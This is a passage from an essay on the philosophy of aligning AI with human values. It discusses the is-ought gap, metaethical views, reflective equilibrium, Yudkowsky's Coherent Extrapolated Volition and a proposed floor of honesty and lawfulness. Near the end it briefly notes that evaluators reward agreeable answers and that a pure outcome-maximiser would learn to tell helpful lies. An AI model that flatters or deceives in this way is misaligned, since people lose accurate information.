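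Wide agreement on principles can hide a conflict, just as wide agreement on a group statement can. Gabriel cites a 2019 review by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. It found that the guidelines were converging on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But they differed greatly in how they interpreted those principles and to whom they applied them. The Christian and the utilitarian can reach an overlapping consensus for different reasons because they agree about what the ban on torture forbids. People who would allocate laptops by need and people who would allocate them by merit can both endorse "fairness" and still disagree about who should get one.

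Organisers could test for this by asking people to apply a principle before they endorse it. If a council had to choose which of twenty pupils got the first ten laptops, its members would soon find out whether they meant the same thing by "fair". They would probably endorse fewer principles, but a government could rely more on the ones they did endorse. Where they still disagreed, the council could publish the minority's reasons with its decision, as many courts do, so that a later council would know what to reconsider.

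None of this would protect a society against a mistake that nearly all its members share. Gabriel points out that people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal, and warns against tying AI too closely to the morality of the present. An assembly chosen by lot from the citizens of a slave-owning society could have deliberated, heard every objection its members could think of, and agreed to keep slavery.

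## From what people value to what should be pursued

Most people today would say that the slave-owning assembly reached the wrong answer. One explanation is that the slaves had no seats. A system that learned from everyone in that society, slaves included, would have had better data. But whoever combined the answers would still have to supply the premise that a slave's answer should count as much as her owner's, because it isn't in the data.

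### The missing premise

In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals reason about what is and is not the case, then start telling readers what they ought to do without explaining the change. Hume thought "ought" expressed a new relation, so these writers needed to explain how they got it from statements of a different kind.

A value learner that recommends a policy makes the same jump:

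1. Most people, suitably asked, prefer to close the schools.
2. Therefore, the society ought to close the schools.

We can conclude what a society should pursue from what its people value only if we also assume that a society ought to do whatever most people prefer when suitably asked. That assumption is itself a claim about what ought to happen.

Polling people about the premise would not establish it. If 95 of the hundred citizens said that a society ought to follow its majority, the pollster would learn only that most of them accept the premise. To conclude that they are right, she would have to assume that majorities are right about such things, and polling people on that assumption would raise the same problem. With a million more respondents, she could be surer of what people prefer, but she would still need the premise. The word "suitably" also leaves open whom to ask and how to word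 the question.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading of Hume's remark is that no evaluative conclusion follows from purely factual premises. R. M. Hare and others call this Hume's Law. It has odd exceptions, because any statement A implies "A or B", whatever B is, as the logician Arthur Prior pointed out in 1960. If sixty citizens want the schools open, it follows that either sixty citizens want them open or the schools ought to close, but this gives nobody a reason to close a school.

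Factual and evaluative statements also may not separate cleanly. Francis Snare observed that, on this reading, Hume just assumes they do. "The headteacher was cruel" seems both to describe what she did and to condemn it. A language model learns from text how people use many words like "cruel", so it may seem to learn values along with facts. But someone who thinks strict discipline is good for children can agree that people use the word this way and still reject the condemnation.

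### Treating judgements as evidence

Learning from data isn't deduction, so Hume's Law may seem not to apply. A doctor can't deduce an infection from a fever, but the fever is good evidence of one. Some interpreters think Hume ruled out only strict proof and left room for probable arguments with moral conclusions. On that interpretation, a system might treat people's moral judgements as a doctor treats thermometer readings, as imperfect measurements of something real.

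Suppose there is a fact about whether the schools ought to stay open, and each citizen independently judges it correctly with probability *r*. If *a* citizens say yes and *b* say no, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that they ought to stay open are

(*r* / (1 − *r*))^(*a* − *b*)

If the vote splits sixty to forty and *r* = 0.6, the odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, in favour. But if *r* = 0.4, because most people have the same prejudice, the odds are about 3,300 to 1 against. If *r* = 0.5, the vote is no evidence either way. With a thousand people and the same split, the odds would be about 10³⁵ to 1, in favour if *r* = 0.6 and against if *r* = 0.4.

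We can't tell from the votes which value of *r* is correct, because a population that is usually right and one that is usually wrong can produce the same record. The reversed reading of Ruth's smoking raised the same problem. A nurse can check a thermometer in boiling water because she knows the water's temperature by other means, but we can only check moral judgements against other judgements.

The best reply is that we are already sure of some cases. Torturing a child for fun is wrong, and a group that denied it would be poor judges. A developer could use a few hundred such cases to estimate how reliable people are. This is a reasonable start, and hardly anyone rejects the normative assumption it needs. But people who are reliable on easy questions may not be reliable on hard ones. People who approved of slavery would have passed this test, because they condemned theft and murder as firmly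 as we do.

### What there would be to learn

Whether a learner could discover anything beyond opinions depends on what moral judgements are about. This is a question in metaethics, and philosophers disagree about the answer.

| View | What makes "the schools ought to close" true | What a learner could discover |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | A moral fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion | Fallible evidence of the fact |
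| Constructivism | The right procedure for choosing would lead to closure | What the procedure produces, once somebody has specified it |
| Relativism | Closure fits the standards of a particular person or group | One answer for each set of standards |
| Expressivism | Nothing, in the ordinary sense, because the speaker is expressing an attitude | Who has which attitudes, and which policies could satisfy them together |

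Moral realism offers a learner the most to discover, because it holds that there are moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of Jane, who thinks eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who denies it. A realist treats their dispute like one about the age of the Earth, in which they can't both be right. This view fits how people argue and explains how an entire society could be mistaken about slavery. Realists find it harder to explain why our judgements should track moral facts. Sharon Street has argued that evolution favoured judgements that helped our ancestors survive, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if these were also the true ones. Realists can answer that survival is generally good, so evolution pushed people towards some moral truths. But that answer starts from a moral judgement that a sceptic won't grant.

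Constructivists hold that a moral claim is true if the right procedure would produce it. Rawls's veil of ignorance is one candidate. Few people would choose a slave-owning society without knowing whether they would be slaves, so the veil rules out slavery without assuming that moral facts exist apart from people. A system with good models of people could in principle run such a procedure. But the veil rules out slavery because it has the premise that everyone's position matters equally built in. Street, also a constructivist, assumes much less. She holds that a person's reasons depend on their own values, once made consistent. Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer, and Street accepts that such a man might be making no mistake. So a constructivist must either build moral premises into the procedure or accept some very unwelcome results.

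According to relativists, moral claims are true or false only relative to a set of standards. This explains why moral codes vary so much, and it gives a learner the easiest task, since it could report that closure is right by the nurse's standards and wrong by her neighbour's. The usual objection, which G. E. Moore made in 1912 against a simple version of the view, is that it leaves no room for moral disagreement. If Jane means only that she disapproves of eating meat and Eric means only that he doesn't, they aren't contradicting each other. More recent relativists reply that Jane and Eric are discussing the same claim, but that its truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it. Any one assessor can then say that at most one of them is right, but a government would still have to choose which assessor's standards to use.

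Expressivists think that a moral judgement is more like a desire or a plan than a belief. Their best argument starts from disagreements between people who use different tests for applying the same word. Plunkett (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics*, examines Hare's version. Hare reasoned that if two such people really disagree, they must mean the same thing by the word, and that this shared meaning is the attitude the word expresses. But people may really disagree without sharing a meaning. Gallie's rival supporters, for example, disagree about who "the champions" are partly because they disagree about how to use the phrase.

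Peter Geach raised another objection to expressivism, based on sentences such as "If closing the schools is wrong, paying someone to close them is wrong". People can say this without disapproving of closure, so "wrong" seems to mean something that doesn't depend on expressing an attitude. Expressivists have detailed answers, which their critics dispute. If expressivism is right, a learner could map everyone's attitudes and search for policies that satisfy as many of them as possible. But anyone who called the resulting compromise the right one would be expressing a further attitude of their own.

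Training on more text is unlikely to show which of the four views is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that philosophers on different sides largely agree about which disputes are moral and how people behave in them. For instance, they can all agree that moral disputes usually involve clashing desires and often arise from disagreements about facts. A model could therefore predict what Jane and Eric will say next without determining what their words are about.

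### Whether disagreement counts against moral facts

People who doubt that a machine could discover moral truths often point out that humans haven't agreed on them. J. L. Mackie used this disagreement to argue against moral facts in 1977. He accepted that disagreement alone proves nothing, since scientists disagree too. But he thought scientists disagree because they are guessing from inadequate evidence, whereas moral codes mostly reflect ways of life. For example, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than the reverse. If ways of life explain moral codes, we don't need moral facts to explain them.

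Realists reply that many moral disagreements have ordinary causes. People may support the death penalty because they have false beliefs about its effects, or resist a moral claim because accepting it would cost them money. Some disagreements are only apparent. Polygamy might be acceptable in one society and not in another because conditions differ, even though both accept the same deeper principles. Derek Parfit added that people have studied ethics without religious constraints for only a short time, so it is too early to give up hope of agreement.

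The disagreements that trouble realists most are those that would persist even if nobody were misinformed, biased or careless. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that they had found a plausible case in research by Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett. Some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North, and Cohen and Nisbett attributed the difference to a culture of honour that permits harsh responses even to small insults. Many settlers in the South were descended from herders, for whom a reputation for violent revenge made cattle theft less likely. Doris and Plakias saw no obvious factual error that would explain why Southerners and Northerners judge such violence differently.

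Doris and Plakias present this conclusion as tentative, and critics have challenged it on several grounds. The argument requires that the difference survive careful reflection by both groups, which Cohen and Nisbett didn't test. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* rejects the explanation based on herding and treats honour as a set of rules for competing over prestige. That makes honour even less like liberal morality, which supports Doris and Plakias's argument. But the article also finds honour's principles plausible in some contexts, and infers that there may be more than one sound morality. A machine learning system that discovered this would still have no single goal to give a society.

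Philosophers also dispute how strongly moral disagreement counts against moral realism. Enoch's *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* argues that it does not undermine realism. On the other side, *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) criticises attempts to explain the disagreement away, including the claim that the parties share the same values.

A more technical argument is about what moral words refer to. Gilbert Harman and Street argued from disagreement to relativism using the principle that we should, within limits, interpret people so that most of their beliefs are true. By this principle, if two societies call very different things "wrong", they are probably talking about different things and are both mostly right. Dogramaci (2021) defends realism against these arguments. The dispute matters for machine learning because a developer who interprets moral language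 in the way that makes speakers most accurate makes it very hard for the system to find a whole society mistaken.

A learning system could contribute some evidence here. Researchers could correct people's factual errors, remove their personal stake as far as possible, and measure how much disagreement remains. But they would have to decide what counts as a shortcoming in someone's judgment. Some philosophers treat the influence of emotion as a distortion, while others think emotions can help us understand a situation, so researchers who calmed Helen down before asking her about the closures would be taking a side in that dispute.

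Persistent disagreement also limits what a learner could discover, even if realism is true. In the formula above, an even split gives odds of one to one whatever *r* is. If well-informed, careful people divide evenly about how many weeks of schooling to give up to prevent one death, there may be a right answer, but their votes don't help a learner find it.

### Better-informed selves

If people's present judgements are unreliable, a machine learning system might do better to predict what those judgements would be if people improved them. This approach is called idealisation, and philosophers proposed several versions of it before computer scientists took it up.

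Rawls's version is called reflective equilibrium. Suppose Helen firmly believes a school shouldn't expel one sick child to protect the rest, but also accepts the principle that schools should always do whatever prevents the most illness. These conflict, so she has to change one. She may restrict the principle, or decide that her sympathy for the child misled her. She continues, also considering rival principles and the arguments for them, until her judgements and principles support one another. A machine could help a great deal by finding conflicts she hadn't noticed. But consistency doesn't guarantee truth, and a slave-owner could probably reach an equilibrium by adjusting his principles to fit slavery.

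Full-information theories test desires by knowledge instead of consistency. In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed assessing a person's desires by whether those desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed asking what a fully informed Helen would want the actual Helen to want. This differs from asking what the informed Helen would want for herself, because she has no use for a doctor's advice but would want the actual Helen to get some. These theories concern what is good for one person, so even if they succeed, somebody has to combine the results for different people.

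David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could take in all the information. To compare the lives she might lead, Helen would need to know what it is like to live each one. If one was life in a closed religious community whose members know little about the alternatives, she couldn't experience it as they do while knowing all the others. She could live the lives one at a time, forgetting each before the next began, but she would eventually have to remember them all at once, and we have no reason to think she would then judge them well.

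Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person who had absorbed so much information would be very different from the person she is meant to advise. If a fully informed Helen loses all interest in her children's schooling, the actual Helen can reasonably ask why that person's opinion should guide her. The objection has less force when the information changes her only slightly, as when she learns the bus timetable.

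### When the order of argument matters

Reflection takes time, so arguments have to come in some order. Suppose that Helen joins the board that will lend out the thousand laptops. She has no view about who should get them, and she accepts a principle if it seems right to her and doesn't conflict with what she already accepts. Two speakers address her:

- The merit speaker argues that pupils who work hard deserve more help.
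- The luck speaker argues that nobody deserves more help because of a trait she owes to luck, and that the capacity for hard work is such a trait.

If Helen hears the merit speaker first, she accepts that hard workers deserve more. She then rejects the luck speaker's principle as too sweeping, because it would deny them this, and lends the laptops by merit. If she hears the luck speaker first, she accepts that luck can't make anyone deserving. Rewarding merit then looks to her like rewarding good fortune, so she rejects the case for merit and lends the laptops to the pupils who need them most.

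In both cases she starts from the same place, learns the same facts and hears the same two arguments, but she ends with different views. Both results are stable, because once she accepts either principle, she rejects the other however often she hears it. A learner that perfectly predicted how she would reflect would find two answers.

One could object that Helen is reflecting badly and should reconsider the principle she accepted first, as Rawls's method allows. That would often help, and it might show her that one argument is weaker. But if each principle looks right when she assumes it and wrong when she assumes the other, reconsidering won't decide between them.

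A fast computer could also simulate every order of the arguments, even though ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders. Suppose 70 per cent of those orders lead Helen to favour lending by need. If the developers treated that as her verdict, they would be taking a majority vote among possible versions of Helen. They would have to justify that voting rule, just as they would for a vote among a hundred citizens.

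### Humanity's extrapolated wishes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies idealisation to the whole human species. It proposes that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI should then act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky illustrates the simplest part of the idea with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense he wants box B.

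The other parts of Yudkowsky's extrapolation go further. In one example, Fred wants to kill Steve and claims he only wants to protect people from him. The AI finds that Fred is moved by hatred, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the wish if he hated less. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as something Fred wants in the relevant sense. People would also grow up together in the extrapolation, because nobody forms values alone.

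Yudkowsky uses three quantities to judge how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much a person's wishes contradict each other, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Distance partly answers Rosati, because a wish that the actual Fred couldn't understand counts for less. Yudkowsky also warns people against using the method on one another, and says that a friend should let the matter drop if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees.

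People's extrapolated wishes may still conflict. The AI would then consider how strong and clear each wish is, as well as how many people share it. A weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. The AI would therefore have to compare how strongly different people feel, and the case of Mia and Omar showed that it can't determine this from their choices.

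It should take much more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not be a good enough reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. Where humanity's future choices are unpredictable, the AI should leave the options open. If the result is too chaotic, it should ask a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing. It might also find that humanity wants nothing in this sense.

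This caution suits a system that could reshape the world, but it doesn't settle the dispute over school closures. Better information would correct false beliefs about the virus, but people's interests and values would still conflict. If the AI then leaves the question open, the current school policy stays in place.

Yudkowsky expects some agreement because many conflicts depend on errors of fact, or on impulses that people would rather not have. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. He admits that he could be wrong. Perhaps 80 per cent of people would remain selfish after extrapolation, and would vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, because they would lose nothing themselves.

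Yudkowsky declined to prevent this with a list of rights. He expected to get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten, and he thought programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world. The most he would allow is a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted result and can only approve it or switch the system off. But a judge who rejects a world of legal torture is using a moral standard that the extrapolation didn't produce. Yudkowsky would answer that the standard comes from a human mind, which is what the system extrapolates. Even so, the judge in this case is overruling the extrapolated majority.

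The method can also have several stable end points, as Helen's reflection did. The programmers choose only a starting procedure, which is meant to work out what procedure people would prefer and then rewrite itself to match. Different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own criterion. Yudkowsky isn't very worried about this, as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. He would let the system try a second order of evaluation if the first produced no agreement, but he warns against searching through many procedures for a result one likes.

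Somebody must decide which changes to a person count as improvements before the computation becomes the question of simple fact he describes. To predict what Fred would think after a year of study, a developer must choose where Fred studies, for example in a philosophy department or a seminary. Asking Fred which he would prefer helps, but the prediction then depends on the preferences he has before studying.

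Yudkowsky says that the result of his proposal would have "no moral authority", and that he would feel no obligation to change his mind if he disagreed with it. He recommends the proposal as a fair way for programmers to avoid imposing their own values on everyone else. Even in his account, the step from what people would want to what an AI ought to do rests on a premise about fairness. He also expected to revise the proposal, and had already changed his mind about some of the rules for handling conflict before he published it.

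### A floor that preferences cannot lower

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should align AI with people's aspirations instead of their aggregated preferences, by setting minimum requirements that no preference can override. The system's objective is competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, but it must be accurate, honest and lawful in doing so. The paper argues for this approach without testing it experimentally.

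Unlike the weights in a welfare function, the constraints hold however large the benefit of breaking them. If a doctor exaggerates how well a treatment works, patients may take it more regularly and recover sooner. A system that only maximised good outcomes would learn to tell such lies. Kazeev and Phan forbid them, though the system may choose what to emphasise. For example, it can write a persuasive sales pitch but can't invent a satisfied customer. If it can't satisfy every constraint, it can refuse.

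Above the floor, they want a system to match its language, manners and assumptions about local law to the user. On real trade-offs, such as growth against conservation, they want it to present the range of reasonable views. They reject adapting to values that fall below the floor, for example by helping someone arrange a bribe because bribery is normal where he lives.

The paper's case against following preferences relies on the gap between what people say they want and what they reward. People say they value honest AI, but evaluators prefer answers that agree with them. In survey data it cites, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say accepting a bribe is never justifiable. Some other figures are weaker evidence about values. About nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say it is common to get a job through personal connections, but someone who says so may be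 complaining about it.

Suppose an official, Karim, rejects the floor. He gets his relatives jobs, considers this a duty to his family, and wants an assistant that will help. Kazeev and Phan could offer him several justifications.

They call the floor objective because each part has an external benchmark. For example, a statement's accuracy depends on the facts, and researchers can check whether officials apply rules predictably. This is an advantage over asking evaluators what they like. But a benchmark can show whether someone meets a standard without showing that he should. Karim can agree that he is breaking the rules and still deny that they matter more than his nephew.

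Another justification is that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. Rawls defended his list of general-purpose resources in a similar way. This is persuasive for most people, and even Karim benefits when others keep their contracts. Yet his goal depends on bending the rules, and a censor's goal depends on hiding the truth. The argument also supports honesty only where honesty is useful, so only a moral premise about deception could explain why a system should refuse to tell a lie that would help a patient recover.

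Kazeev and Phan also appeal to Karim's aspirations. He may want to live in a country where officials are honest, even though he isn't honest himself. If so, they can tell him that the floor serves something he cares about. But, as with Ruth's smoking, treating his aspirations as his real values and his conduct as a lapse requires a normative assumption. And if he sincerely thinks that loyalty to family is the higher ideal, he has no such aspiration for them to appeal to.

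Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of the floor belongs to some tradition. They suggest publishing each version with its reasons, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it. That would give Karim a fair hearing, and so a reason to respect the result even if he loses.

The floor also seems too low to rule out some of the practices that motivate it. Kazeev and Phan want AI systems not to endorse caste segregation or violence against children, although hundreds of millions of people approve of them. By their figures, about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think raising a child properly requires physical punishment, which is legal at home in over 130 jurisdictions. An accurate system would have to tell parents about the harm. But a parent could accept the evidence and still believe she has a duty to hit a disobedient child, and a system could help her without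 lying or breaking the law.

Segregation that is written into law and predictably enforced raises the same difficulty. Kazeev and Phan say that the rule of law doesn't mean obeying every statute, and that unjust laws are a separate problem. But to identify a law as unjust, a system would need a principle such as the equal standing of persons. Accuracy, honesty and predictable rules don't include that principle. For example, an honest assistant could have kept accurate accounts for a slave-owner where slavery was legal.

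For the school closures, the floor would mostly improve the debate. It would allow either closing or opening, since both are lawful and can be defended honestly. A system built on this plan would show the hundred citizens what harm an eight-week closure would probably do and whom it would protect, set out the reasonable positions, and leave the decision to them.
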